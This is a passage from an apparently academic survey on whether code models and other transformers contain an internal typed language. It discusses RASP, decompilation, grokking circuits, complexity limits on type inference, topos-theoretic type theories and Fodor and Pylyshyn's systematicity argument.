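The evidence on condition 3 is mixed. Code models sort values of basic types into categories that are partly shared between languages and partly independent of names. It is less clear that the models consistently use these categories to decide what can be combined. The best evidence that they do is how well the probes identified the correct function in annotated code, but matching words could also explain that result. In unannotated code, where word matching isn't possible, the probes did only slightly better than guessing.

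There is no good evidence yet for condition 4, that a rule derives the type of a whole from the types of its parts. The result's type is either written next to the gap or decodable only about as well as a guess between two functions would allow. The probes' training data also covered all the types and held out no particular combinations, so even a high score would not have shown that the rule was general.

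Gorgone and Carcassi have published their dataset, so other researchers could check the guessing explanation directly by looking at the probe's mistakes on unannotated programs whose two functions return different types. If that explanation is right, most of the wrong answers should be the other function's return type. If the model applies the rule and the probe reads the result imperfectly, the mistakes should more often be similar types, such as a decimal number in place of a whole one. Activation patching could then test whether the model applies the rule. If it does, replacing a number with text in the activations for the argument should change both the function the model chooses and the type of the result.

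## Can a formal program be read out of trained weights?

If researchers could recover a network's program from its weights, they could check a typing rule directly instead of testing it on one expression after another. Some have done the reverse and turned programs into weights. Both tasks require a programming language whose operations match a transformer's.

### A programming language for transformers

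Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed such a language, called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). A RASP program works with sequences that have one entry per token, and with tables that have one row and one column per token. It has three main kinds of operation:

- Elementwise operations calculate each entry of a sequence from the entries at the same position, as an MLP does.
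- `select` compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition. The resulting table corresponds to an attention pattern.
- `aggregate` averages the entries that each row of the table selects, as an attention head does with its values.

This program reverses a text:

```
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For the input "hey", it works as follows.

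1. `indices` numbers the positions 0, 1, 2, and `length - indices - 1` is therefore 2, 1, 0.
2. `select` marks the places where the two sequences match, so position 0 selects position 2, position 1 selects itself, and position 2 selects position 0:

```
              h  e  y
position 0    0  0  1
position 1    0  1  0
position 2    1  0  0
```

3. `aggregate` fetches the selected letters, which gives "yeh".

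The program also has to calculate the length. It marks the first position with 1 and the others with 0, averages over all positions to get 1/3, and divides 1 by the result. Since `flip` needs this number, the attention steps must happen in two successive layers. RASP has no loops that run longer for longer inputs, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

RASP has a simple type system. `select` takes two sequences and returns a table, while `aggregate` takes a table and a sequence and returns a sequence, so `aggregate(tokens, tokens)` is ill typed. A transformer's wiring enforces these types, because a head can use its attention weights only to average values. No activation has to record whether something is a table or a sequence, just as a compiled program can run without a record of its types.

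### From programs to weights

*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. So some transformers carry out these programs exactly, but we don't know from this that training produces such transformers. Compiled networks also differ from trained ones. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), the heads in compiled networks use only hard attention, which selects positions outright instead of weighting them, and the networks often have more layers than they need.

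A RASP program can include grammatical categories. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) describes a handwritten program for turning English sentences into logical formulas. The program looks up each word's part of speech and, for each verb, up to four verb types, because a verb such as "liked" can occur in several constructions. So a transformer could, in principle, combine words by category.

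Weiss and colleagues also trained transformers on some of their tasks. One reached 99.9% accuracy on a counting task, with attention patterns like those of the RASP program, but its training explicitly rewarded matching them. Trained networks resembled the programs to varying degrees. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) points out that the match was only partial for reversal.

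### Transformers that convert to Python

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) changed the transformer so that every trained network corresponds to a program. Each component writes its result to a separate part of each token's vector, which serves as a named variable. One kind of attention head reads three variables, selects a single position and copies a value from it, while another kind counts matching positions. The MLPs are lookup tables.

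Training normally works by small adjustments, but the choice of a variable is all or nothing. So the network starts with a weighted mixture of the options for each choice, and training gradually shifts the weight until the choice is definite. The researchers then convert the trained network into Python.

They tested this method on seven tasks from the RASP paper, with inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens. Accuracy was above 99% on five tasks, 98.4% on a double counting task, and 75.7% on ranking letters by frequency. Accuracy fell on longer inputs, and in the hardest setting it fell by over 50 points more than a standard transformer's did.

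Each line of these programs is readable, but a whole program can be hard to understand. In one sorting program of about 300 lines, an attention head attends to a 1 when filling an early position and to a 4 when filling a later one, and the program adds up many such clues. A person probably wouldn't call this method a sorting algorithm, even though they would recognize its output as sorted.

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, repeated the experiments with a stricter measure. The usual score counts each position of an answer separately, so a wrong answer can still earn most of the points. They also counted how many answers were entirely correct:

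| Task | Positions correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Two kinds of bracket | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Addition with hints | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Ranking by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |

Even a perfect score on a test set can hide errors. One program, which counts how often each number occurs, got every test example right but answered six when the input was seven copies of the number 4. The Python code showed that the program counted the seven copies correctly but could not output seven, because no training example had required that answer. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new networks, which were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven values. No probe or patch could give this kind of guarantee, although it covers only short inputs.

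The code only partly explains the program's output, because a table of learned weights still converts the variables into an answer. In the ranking task, one program correctly counted four 4s, but the weights attached to this count made it list 4 a second time instead of 3.

The conversion can also lose much of what the network has learned. Partway through training on addition, a network that still used mixtures was 90.5% accurate, while the program extracted from it at that point was only 14.2% accurate. The network evidently relied on the mixtures in a way that the discrete program could not reproduce. The designers also chose in advance which variables hold categories and which hold numbers, so this distinction is not evidence that training creates types.

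### Decompiling ordinary transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from small transformers with standard design and training.

1. They rewrite the transformer in D-RASP, a version of RASP with softmax attention. Every path through the attention layers gets its own variable, usually expressed in tokens or positions instead of arbitrary directions.
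2. They remove lines as long as the output stays nearly the same.
3. Where possible, they replace the remaining matrices with simple conditions such as "same token" or "previous position".

The first step is provably exact if a linear operation can replace layer normalization, which rescales the vectors between layers. The program is very long before it is pruned. For a four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent letter in a text, pruning cut it from 16,201,616 lines to three. The first line averages all the tokens to get each letter's share of the text, the second uses the shares as scores, and the third turns the scores into probabilities.

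Another program copies lists without repeated items, such as 14 23 6 9. One attention step records at each position which token came before it. After the model has written 23, a second step finds the position after 23 in the original list and copies its token, 6. Friedman and colleagues found the same two steps in one of their networks. Other researchers have found them in language models and call the attention heads involved induction heads.

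Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program makes exactly the same predictions as the transformer on at least 90% of inputs, so the two may disagree on one input in ten. They trained transformers on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150:

| | Tasks | Best model works on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 11 | 8 | 8 |
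| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 |

None of the best models that failed on longer inputs could be decompiled. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that such models contain no short program. But a failed decompilation may be due to the method. Five models trained on formal languages worked perfectly on longer inputs but could not be decompiled, because layer normalization mattered too much. One of them had learned only repetitions of "abab".

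The researchers trained ten networks per task from different random starting points. On one task, they decompiled two networks into programs even though none of the ten worked reliably on longer inputs. All ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter decompiled to the same program, while seven networks trained on a harder copying task produced four different programs.

The extracted program most relevant to recursion (condition 5) is the one for brackets nested up to four deep. It allows a closing bracket if more brackets have opened than closed, an opening bracket if fewer than four are open, and the end of the text if the numbers are equal. The network produces correctly nested text by comparing the frequencies of opening and closing brackets, and never represents one pair of brackets inside another. With two kinds of bracket, these counts would not be enough, because "([)]" and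 "([])" contain the same brackets but only the second is correctly nested.

Huang and colleagues doubt that a short program could describe a whole language model, though short programs might describe parts of one. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) showed a language model examples of where individual attention heads attend and asked it to write Python programs that predict each head's pattern from the text. Replacing a quarter of the heads in three language models with such programs increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. The programs reproduce only where a head attends, and the original weights still determine what information it passes on.

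### Networks trained on grammars

Context-free grammars bring the search closer to typing rules. Such a grammar has rules like these:

```
S  → NP VP
VP → V NP
```

The second rule makes "chase dogs" a verb phrase (VP), because "chase" is a verb and "dogs" is a noun phrase (NP). The first rule then makes "cats chase dogs" a sentence (S). Each rule derives the category of a phrase from the categories of its parts, as the application rule does for types. However, a grammar has a fixed list of categories, while a type theory can always form new types such as (A → B) → C.

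Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained GPT-style transformers on artificial grammars of this kind in Part 1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023). The sentences could be hundreds of tokens long, and short stretches were ambiguous. A parser usually handles such ambiguity with dynamic programming, which records the possible categories of every short stretch and combines neighbouring stretches into longer ones. The transformers learned to write correct sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li report that the hidden states precisely capture the structure of the grammar, and that the attention patterns resemble how information flows in dynamic programming.

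A network could learn such categories from text alone. According to *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026), earlier studies found that deep networks group strings of tokens by their correlations with the task, then group those groups, rebuilding the tree from the bottom up. For example, "cats" and "the old dog" could end up in one category because similar words surround them.

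This result supports the idea of an internal language with categories, general rules and recursion (conditions 3 to 5) more than any other in this section. But attention patterns can resemble an algorithm without the network carrying it out. A stronger test would replace the state for a noun phrase with the state for a verb phrase and check whether the network continues as the grammar requires. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that models coped well with faulty beginnings of sentences only if the training data included grammatical errors. Models trained only on well-formed text may therefore learn little about how to handle errors, and the same could be true of models trained only on well-typed code.

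### Addition by rotation

Some networks use an exact algorithm that looks nothing like the manipulation of symbols. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small transformers that had learned modular addition. This works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. The networks turn numbers into angles and add the angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150 degrees. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) gives the steps, which for this example are:

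1. The embedding represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle. This gives (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two pairs using the formulas for adding angles:

```
cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.5
sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = 0.87
```

3. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(a + b − c). The result is highest, at 1, when c has the same angle as the sum. The angle here is 60 degrees, so the answer is 2.

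The neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, score 0.87, close to the correct answer's 1. The networks widen this gap by doing the same calculation on several circles at different speeds. If each hour is 150 degrees on a second circle, 1 and 3 score −0.87 there, for a total of 0. The correct answer totals 2, and no other answer totals more than 1.

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this algorithm by examining the weights and activations and by removing individual frequencies. They also found that the networks first memorized sums, then gradually built the circuit for rotation, and finally dropped the memorized answers. Other networks solve the same problem with a different algorithm, or with several at once, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024).

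Like the pocket calculator, such a network has a general rule for content but no types. A researcher can therefore recover an exact, readable algorithm from a network without finding a language of types in it.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theory limits which programs a transformer can carry out, however well it is trained. The relevant class of problems, TC⁰, contains those that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length. The circuits may grow wider with the input, but only polynomially, and their gates can count, for example by testing whether more than half of their inputs are 1.

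*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that log-precision transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰. In a log-precision transformer, the number of bits in each stored number grows with the logarithm of the input's length. A fixed-depth circuit can compute each layer, because a layer mainly multiplies and adds many numbers in parallel, and the number of layers doesn't grow with the input. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to much higher precision than anyone uses in practice.

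Type inference, which means working out the types in a program that doesn't declare them, probably lies outside this class. *Linear lambda calculus and PTIME-completeness* (Mairson, 2004) gives another proof of the known theorem that type inference for the simply typed lambda calculus is P-complete. P is the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and a problem in P is P-complete if a simple procedure can translate every other problem in P into it.

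The proof works because types can carry out logical calculations. We can define "true" as a function that returns the first of two inputs and "false" as one that returns the second:

```
true  = λx. λy. x   :  A → B → A
false = λx. λy. y   :  C → D → D
```

`true` and `false` have different types, so we can tell the truth value from the type alone. We can define `not b` as `b false true`, which returns `false` if `b` is `true` and vice versa. Type inference handles `not true` as follows.

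1. The term becomes `true false true`, and the first `true` has the type A → B → A.
2. Its first input is `false`, so A must be C → D → D.
3. The result has type A, which is now C → D → D, the type of "false".

We have found the value of `not true` without running it. *Type inference for the simply-typed lambda calculus is complete for PTIME* (1991) shows how to build whole logic circuits in the same way, so that the inferred type gives the circuit's output. Calculating a circuit's output is P-complete.

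Together, the two theorems lead to a limit on transformers:

1. Suppose a transformer with fixed weights could infer the types of terms of any size in a single pass.
2. Type inference would then be in TC⁰.
3. We could solve any problem in P by translating it into type inference, so every such problem would be in TC⁰ too, provided the translation is simple enough for TC⁰.
4. P and TC⁰ would therefore be the same class.

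The usual definition of P-completeness also allows translations that need only logarithmic memory but may be slightly too complex for TC⁰. With such a translation, the conclusion would be that logarithmic memory is enough to solve every problem in P. Nobody has disproved either conclusion, but most complexity theorists believe both are false.

*Transformer Models for Type Inference in the Simply Typed Lambda Calculus* (2023) calls type inference in this calculus trivial and proposes it as a test for transformers, because students can learn it from a few examples. The task can still test a transformer even though an ordinary program can solve it quickly, because longer terms may require more consecutive steps, while a transformer has the same number of layers for every term.

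The limit also doesn't apply to terms of bounded size. There are only finitely many of them, so a large enough network could store all their types or have enough layers for the longest calculation. Real models have a maximum input length, so the theorem can't show that a particular model lacks a typing rule for programs that fit within that length. But it suggests that any such rule will eventually fail as terms get larger.

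A model can also avoid the limit by writing out intermediate steps, because the number of consecutive steps then grows with the length of the derivation. Type inference takes polynomial time, so a derivation of polynomial length is enough in principle. However, nesting that the model writes out doesn't count towards condition 5.

Finally, the theorem concerns terms without declared types, so it does not rule out a transformer that checks terms like `inc (len s)`, where the types of `inc`, `len` and `s` are given.

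### Counting programs and longer inputs

Training may not find a program even when a transformer could in principle carry it out. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) used a restricted form of RASP to study when transformers generalize to longer inputs. The paper conjectures that a transformer trained on short inputs will also work on longer ones if a short RASP program solves the task.

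Researchers have since made this more precise with a simpler language called C-RASP. Its programs count how many positions so far meet some condition, and compare sums of such counts. For example, a text with one kind of bracket is balanced if it meets these two conditions:

```
opened − closed ≥ 0    at every position
opened − closed = 0    at the end
```

Huang and colleagues prove that C-RASP can express exactly the same functions as a restricted form of D-RASP that rounds its results, does not refer to positions and limits the numbers in its matrices. C-RASP is also strictly weaker than a logic that can describe every log-precision transformer. If the conjecture is right, transformers therefore generalize to longer inputs on only some of the tasks they could solve in principle.

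Copying illustrates the connection between programs and generalization. A transformer trained on lists without repetitions correctly copied 99.1% of lists with 101 to 150 tokens. When the lists consisted of only two symbols in random order, the best model copied none correctly. The program with two attention steps explains the difference. It finds the next token by looking for what followed the current one, and this is ambiguous when the current token occurs many times.

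For typing, the conjecture suggests looking for the simplest program that could pass a test. Consider nested functions with one argument each, such as `inc (inc (len s))`. Leaving out the brackets, we only need to know which symbols may follow which:

| Symbol | May be followed by |
|---|---|
| `inc` | `inc`, `len`, or a variable of type Int |
| `len` | a variable of type String |

This table accepts every well-typed chain of these functions, however deep, and rejects every ill-typed one, such as `inc (inc s)`. Huang and colleagues extracted this kind of program from a network that had learned texts made of some a's, then some b's, and so on up to e. The program uses only the current letter to determine which letters may come next.

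A network could therefore classify such chains correctly at any depth without deriving the type of any subexpression. A function with two arguments, such as `add`, makes the test harder. In `add (inc (inc (len s))) s`, the last `s` is the wrong type for the second argument of `add`, but the entire first argument separates it from `add`. To detect the error, a network has to work out which function takes the last `s` as an argument, and a table of permitted neighbours doesn't contain this information.

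## Does category theory give every network a type theory?

*Topos and Stacks of Deep Neural Networks* (Belfiore and Bennequin, 2021) uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the arrows between them, to associate a Martin-Löf type theory, the kind with dependent types, with every deep neural network. By comparison, researchers who try to extract programs from trained networks succeed with only some of them. But the type theory depends only on how the layers are connected and on the symmetries that a mathematician assigns to them, not on the weights, so it can't show what a network has learned.

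### Types for layers

A category consists of objects and arrows, and two arrows combine into one whenever the first ends where the second starts. For example, sets and the functions between them form a category. Network layers also fit this description. A layer that takes three numbers and returns two is an arrow from ℝ³ to ℝ², and only a layer that takes two numbers can follow it.

The interpretability researcher Chris Olah compared layers to typed functions in a 2015 essay, *Neural Networks, Types, and Functional Programming*. Two functions compose only if their types agree, and Olah suggested that two layers compose only if their representations agree. If we joined the first half of one trained network to the second half of another, the combination would usually fail even if the vectors had the right length, because each network encodes information in its own way. In this sense, training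 creates something like a type at each boundary between layers. But it creates only one per boundary, and a typing rule needs several distinct types.

Later work made the comparison between layers and functions precise. Jia, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Category-Theoretical and Topos-Theoretical Frameworks in Machine Learning*, survey this research. One construction, called Para, treats the weights as an extra input. A layer from ℝ³ to ℝ² has six weights, and a layer from ℝ² to ℝ has two, so they combine as follows:

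```
first layer:    ℝ⁶ × ℝ³ → ℝ²
second layer:   ℝ² × ℝ² → ℝ
both together:  ℝ² × ℝ⁶ × ℝ³ → ℝ
```

Another construction, called Lens, adds the backward pass of training. It pairs each forward function A → B with a backward function A × B′ → A′, which takes a layer's input and a desired change to the layer's output, and returns the desired change to the input. Together, Para and Lens can describe an entire training procedure as a composition of typed parts.

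These types matter in practice because a program stops with an error if it multiplies a vector by a matrix of the wrong size. But the designer chooses them before training. In a code model, the vectors for a number `n` and a text `s` have the same length, so both have the type ℝᵈ, and these types do not rule out `inc s`.

### Sets that vary over the layers

Belfiore and Bennequin start with the graph of a network's layers. In the simplest case, the layers form a chain. They assign to each layer the set of all activities it could have, and to each connection the function that the weights compute. A network with three layers becomes

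```
X₁ → X₂ → X₃
```

The weights determine the two functions in this diagram. Any other three sets connected by functions in the same way also give a diagram, and all such diagrams form a category. An arrow from one diagram to another consists of one function per layer, and we must get the same result whether we move to the next layer first or to the other diagram first.

This category is a topos, so we can treat its objects much like sets, except that each "set" varies from layer to layer. We can form pairs, subsets and function spaces, and use logic to reason about them. Every topos also has a typed internal language, in which the types are the objects of the topos and the terms are its arrows. "Internal" here means internal to the topos, and does not refer to what happens inside the network when it runs.

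The topos of a network contains diagrams for all possible weights. It also has an object that represents the weights. At each layer of a chain, this object holds the weights of the connections still to come, so the first layer has all of them and the last has none. Belfiore and Bennequin describe training as a flow that moves this object's elements around, which does not change the topos.

Few modern networks are simple chains, so Belfiore and Bennequin add points to the graph wherever several layers feed into one. These points hold the combined activities of the incoming layers, and the result is still a topos.

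### Four truth values in three layers

In ordinary set theory, a statement about an element is either true or false. In the topos of a chain, it can be true at some layers and not at others, but once true, it stays true at all later layers.

Suppose that each layer holds one whole number. The first connection doubles the number, and the second adds 1. Let p be the statement "the number is above 6". If a number is above 6, it remains so after doubling or adding 1, so p meets the requirement. Four inputs show all the possible patterns:

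| Input | Numbers at the three layers | Is p true? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7, 14, 15 | yes, yes, yes |
| 4 | 4, 8, 9 | no, yes, yes |
| 3 | 3, 6, 7 | no, no, yes |
| 2 | 2, 4, 5 | no, no, no |

These four patterns are the truth values of a three-layer chain. The first is "true" and the last is "false", with two values in between. A chain of n layers has n + 1 truth values.

Negation also has to stay true once it is true. "Not p" therefore holds at a layer only if p is false there and at every later layer. For the input 3, p is false at the first layer but becomes true at the third, so "not p" doesn't hold at the first layer either:

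```
               layer 1   layer 2   layer 3
p                no        no        yes
not p            no        no        no
p or not p       no        no        yes
true             yes       yes       yes
```

"P or not p" is therefore not fully true. The same happens for the input 4, where p holds from the second layer on. This logic, called intuitionistic, is also the usual logic of Martin-Löf's type theory, where proving "p or not p" requires a proof of p or a proof of not p.

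Belfiore and Bennequin take the intermediate values to mean that a proposition becomes increasingly determined towards the last layer, which they consider a good description of what happens inside networks. But the layer at which a statement becomes true also depends on how we choose the statement. Let q mean that the number is above 2 at the first layer, above 5 at the second and above 6 at the third. For whole numbers, q is true exactly when the final number will be above 6. With the input 3, q is true at all three layers and p only at the last, although the network performs the same calculation in both cases.

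If training changed the first connection so that it tripled the number, the input 3 would give 3, 9 and 10, and the value of p would change from "no, no, yes" to "no, yes, yes". The weights therefore affect which truth value a statement has, but not which truth values exist or how "or" and "not" work. Those come from the order of the layers, so any process with three steps in a fixed order, such as a simple recipe, has the same four truth values.

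### From symmetries to dependent types

The type theory requires more structure than the order of the layers, so Belfiore and Bennequin add symmetries. For instance, many layers in a convolutional network for images treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears. We can describe such a symmetry with a groupoid, a category in which every arrow can be reversed. Its objects might be the possible placements of a shape, and its arrows the movements between them.

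A stack assigns a groupoid to each layer, called the fibre over that layer, and a map between groupoids to each connection. In an image network, the early layers might have all shifts of the image as symmetries, and the last layers might have none. Ordinary logic applies within a single groupoid, so "p or not p" fails only when we compare layers.

Maps called fibrations represent dependent types. For the sequence type Aⁿ, we can picture the set of all sequences of length n sitting above each whole number n. The map that sends each sequence to its length describes this family of sets. A fibration is a similar family with groupoids in place of sets, where any arrow between two objects in the base can be lifted to an arrow between objects above them, so the family respects the symmetries of its base.

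This gives a dictionary between type theory and groupoids:

| Type theory | Groupoids over the layers |
|---|---|
| context Γ | a stack whose connections meet certain fibration conditions |
| type A in context Γ | a fibration from A to Γ |
| term a : A | a consistent choice of one object of A above each object of Γ |
| substitution | moving a family from one base to another |
| proof that a and b are equal | a path from a to b |

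The last line may look strange because it allows several proofs of the same equality. For example, a square can be rotated onto itself in four ways (by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees), and each rotation counts as a separate proof that the square equals itself.

Martin Hofmann and Thomas Streicher had already used this dictionary for groupoids, without any network. Belfiore and Bennequin extend it to the layers of a network in three steps.

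1. They show that the stacks over a given network form a model category. This structure, due to Daniel Quillen, singles out three kinds of maps: fibrations, cofibrations (here roughly the inclusions) and weak equivalences, which connect objects that count as the same. Quillen's axioms specify how the three interact.
2. They work out which maps are fibrations. Along a chain, each connection between the layers' groupoids must itself be a fibration. Where several layers feed into one, a single condition applies to all of them together.
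3. They apply a result of Peter Arndt and Krzysztof Kapulkin, who found two further axioms that allow one to derive a Martin-Löf type theory from a model category. One of these axioms provides the dependent function types.

The second step is also useful in logic. Belfiore and Bennequin prove that if the connections are fibrations, one can translate logical formulas from later layers to earlier ones. One can translate them forwards too if one uses groupoids and the connections also cover every object and arrow of the next layer.

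### The same theory before and after training

This construction doesn't use the values of the weights, so a network has the same topos and type theory with random weights as after training, provided we choose the same fibres. Training a code model to write correct programs therefore doesn't change its type theory.

The type theory can also include types unrelated to what the network does. We can add a type Int by placing the same set of whole numbers at every layer, and a type String by doing the same with texts. With `len` and `inc` defined as before, the type theory accepts `inc (len s)` and rejects `inc s`. This works for every network, including one that only distinguishes cats from dogs in photographs. The formal system has everything that the five conditions require, but the construction provides no evidence that the network uses any of it. Sutter and colleagues' arbitrarily complex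 alignment maps had a similar weakness.

A mathematician can therefore use the internal language of the topos to describe the network, whatever the network does, so the description doesn't show that the network itself uses that language.

The type theory could reflect training if we chose the fibres to match what the network learned. The small networks that learned modular addition represented numbers by angles, although nobody had built rotations into them. Assigning rotations to their layers would therefore be a claim about what they had learned, and we could test it by rotating the activations and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. But the evidence for the claim would come from this experiment, and the type theory would only describe the result.

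Belfiore and Bennequin call their framework a mixture of an analysis of how networks function and a conjectural frame for improving them. Jia and colleagues consider this line of work innovative, but note that its applicability to practical machine learning is still debated.

### Semantic functioning

Belfiore and Bennequin's separate concept of semantic functioning does depend on the weights. It concerns what a network's activities imply about the answer it should give.

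1. For each input, the task specifies which propositions should be true at the output, such as "there is a cat in the picture".
2. At each layer, we sort the activities into groups.
3. We assign a set of propositions to each group.
4. For every input, the propositions at each layer must agree with those required at the output, whichever way we translate between layers.

One can then measure how informative a layer is by the share of the required decisions that its propositions settle, averaged over the inputs. Changing the weights changes the activities and therefore which groupings work.

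This is much closer to a claim about learning, but the general definition doesn't limit how complicated the grouping may be. A network with random weights usually has different activities for different inputs, so we could group these activities by the correct answer and label each group with it, just as a powerful probe can learn a task itself. The definition is informative only if we restrict the groups. In their experiments, Belfiore and Bennequin did this strictly by requiring a proposition to correspond to a nearly constant activity of a single neuron.

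### Logical cells in small networks

Belfiore, Bennequin and Giraud (2021), in *Logical Information Cells I*, looked for such neurons in networks with one to three hidden layers of 25 to 55 units each. The activation function was tanh, which maps every value to between −1 and 1.

The first task came from research on neurons in monkeys. The eye, the hand or both together move in some direction. Each of 55 input units responds most strongly to a particular direction, which can differ depending on what is moving. The network has to report the direction and what moved.

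With one hidden layer, 35 of the 50 hidden units had activity of the same sign for two of the three cases, whatever the direction, and changed sign only for the third. If such a unit is always positive for the hand and for both together, negative activity shows that only the eye moved. But the unit gives this information only for some directions, so other directions require other units.

With two hidden layers, units appeared in the second that had opposite signs for two cases, whatever the direction. Three kinds of them are enough to solve the whole problem:

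| Unit | Eye | Hand | Both | If positive, rules out | If negative, rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | varies | + | − | both | hand |
| II | + | − | varies | hand | eye |
| III | + | varies | − | both | eye |

When the eye moves, units II and III are positive. Unit II rules out the hand, and unit III rules out the eye and hand moving together, which leaves the eye. The other two cases work the same way. Belfiore and colleagues call units with this kind of fixed response logical cells. In a network with three hidden layers, 18 of the 25 units in the last hidden layer either followed these patterns or completely separated one case from the other two, and none still relied on particular directions.

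Depth seemed to matter more than size. When the researchers kept two hidden layers but doubled the second to 50 units, most of the logical cells disappeared, even though this network had more weights than the one with three hidden layers (about 5,450 compared with 4,725). The output format mattered too. They normally represented the three cases by the corners of a triangle. When they used the numbers −1, 0 and 1 instead, which puts the hand in the middle, the network still classified movements well but had too few logical cells to account for its performance, so a network can solve the task without them.

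### Red and green bars

The second task was to look at a red bar and a green bar on a line or circle and decide whether they are disjoint, overlap partly, or have one inside the other. One can define these relations with "for all" and "there exists". For example, the green bar is inside the red one if every green point is also red.

With two hidden layers, the networks for the circle used something like Fourier analysis, which represents a quantity as a sum of waves. In the first hidden layer, activity varied in waves with the position of each bar. In the second, it depended on the difference between the two positions, which resembles how other networks add numbers by rotation. Some units in the second layer responded to each of the three relations.

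When the network had three hidden layers, the waves disappeared from the last one. That layer had 15 units for "disjoint", 10 for "inside" and none for "partly overlapping". The output layer can still compute the third relation, because it holds whenever the other two do not. That relation also has the most complex logical definition, which Belfiore and colleagues think may explain why no unit represents it directly.

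The paper's accuracy figures are not entirely consistent. It reports an error of around 1% on both tasks with one or more hidden layers, but elsewhere describes a dramatic improvement between one and two hidden layers on the task with the bars. The comparison between two and three layers is more reliable, because the error stayed at about 1% while the method changed. Networks with nearly the same accuracy can therefore compute their answers in very different ways, only some of which look like logic.

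### How much the logical cells show

There is some evidence that the networks use these units. In a version of the task with a third, blue bar, Belfiore and colleagues examined groups of three units in the last hidden layer and counted how many of the answers each group could settle by logic alone. Groups that could settle more answers tended to have larger weights to the output. This is only a correlation, and the researchers did not edit the units' activities. One could test the first task by making every copy of unit II negative when the eye moves. Together with unit III, this would rule out "eye" and "both", so the output should shift towards "hand".

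The experimental design also favoured logical cells, because the researchers multiplied the input to tanh by a constant, partly to push activities towards −1 and 1. They didn't report how many logical cells an untrained network of the same design would have, and left the variation in cell counts to later work.

The researchers also chose which propositions to look for, and acknowledge that the results depend on this choice because nobody could test all propositions. One of their results shows that a chosen proposition can misdescribe what a unit responds to. In the first version of the task with the bars, the green bar was always shorter than the red one. When the researchers swapped the colours, the error rose to 12%, and units that had seemed to respond to red without green now responded to green without red, because they had been comparing a long bar with a short one. Only training with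 bars of varying lengths in both colours produced units that distinguished the colours as well. For condition 3, a unit that responds to length instead of colour would be a category based on a surface cue, much like a type that a model infers from a variable's name.

Finally, every proposition the researchers found was a combination of the answers they had trained the network to give. In the networks trained on varied lengths, no unit recorded just which bar was longer, although this would have helped decide which one could be inside the other. The units rule out answers until one is left, which doesn't require functions and arguments or a rule that derives the type of a result. In a passage they mark as "not necessary to read", Belfiore and colleagues do relate the experiments to topos theory.

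## Must a network that generalises systematically contain an internal language?

An older philosophical argument starts from a network's behaviour, whereas the type theory that Belfiore and Bennequin derive for a network does not depend on what the network can do. According to this argument, a network that has learned "cats chase dogs" can also handle "dogs chase cats" only if its representations have parts and its processing depends on how those parts fit together. If the argument is sound, behaviour alone could show that a network has an internal language.

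### The language of thought

In 1975 Jerry Fodor proposed that people think in an internal language. On this hypothesis, a thought is made of simpler representations, much as a sentence is made of words, and its meaning depends on what those parts mean and how they are arranged. Mental processes respond to this arrangement. For example, the rule that leads from "it is raining and it is cold" to "it is raining" works for any two statements joined by "and".

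The hypothesis addressed a problem that behaviourism had left open. Behaviourists explained behaviour through learned associations between stimuli and responses but, as Russin and colleagues recount, these associations could not explain how people understand sentences they have never met before. Someone who knows the words and has rules for combining them can work out the meaning. Fodor considered this explanation the "only game in town". The argument is an inference to the best explanation, so it is weaker if another explanation works.

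### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used the hypothesis to challenge neural networks as models of the mind:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. Structured representations explain this. The two thoughts have the same constituents, and each constituent contributes roughly the same content to both.
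3. Without constituent structure, systematicity would be an accident. A network could just as well represent that John loves Mary and have no way to represent that Mary loves John.
4. A network without constituent structure is therefore very unlikely to be systematic, so it is not a good model of thought.
5. A network with constituent structure, and with processes that respond to it, implements a symbol system. The symbolic theory then explains thinking, and the network explains only how the hardware carries it out.

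Both sides agree that a network can implement a symbol system. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that artificial neurons can act as logic gates, and Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded the point. The dispute is about networks that nobody designed to work with symbols.

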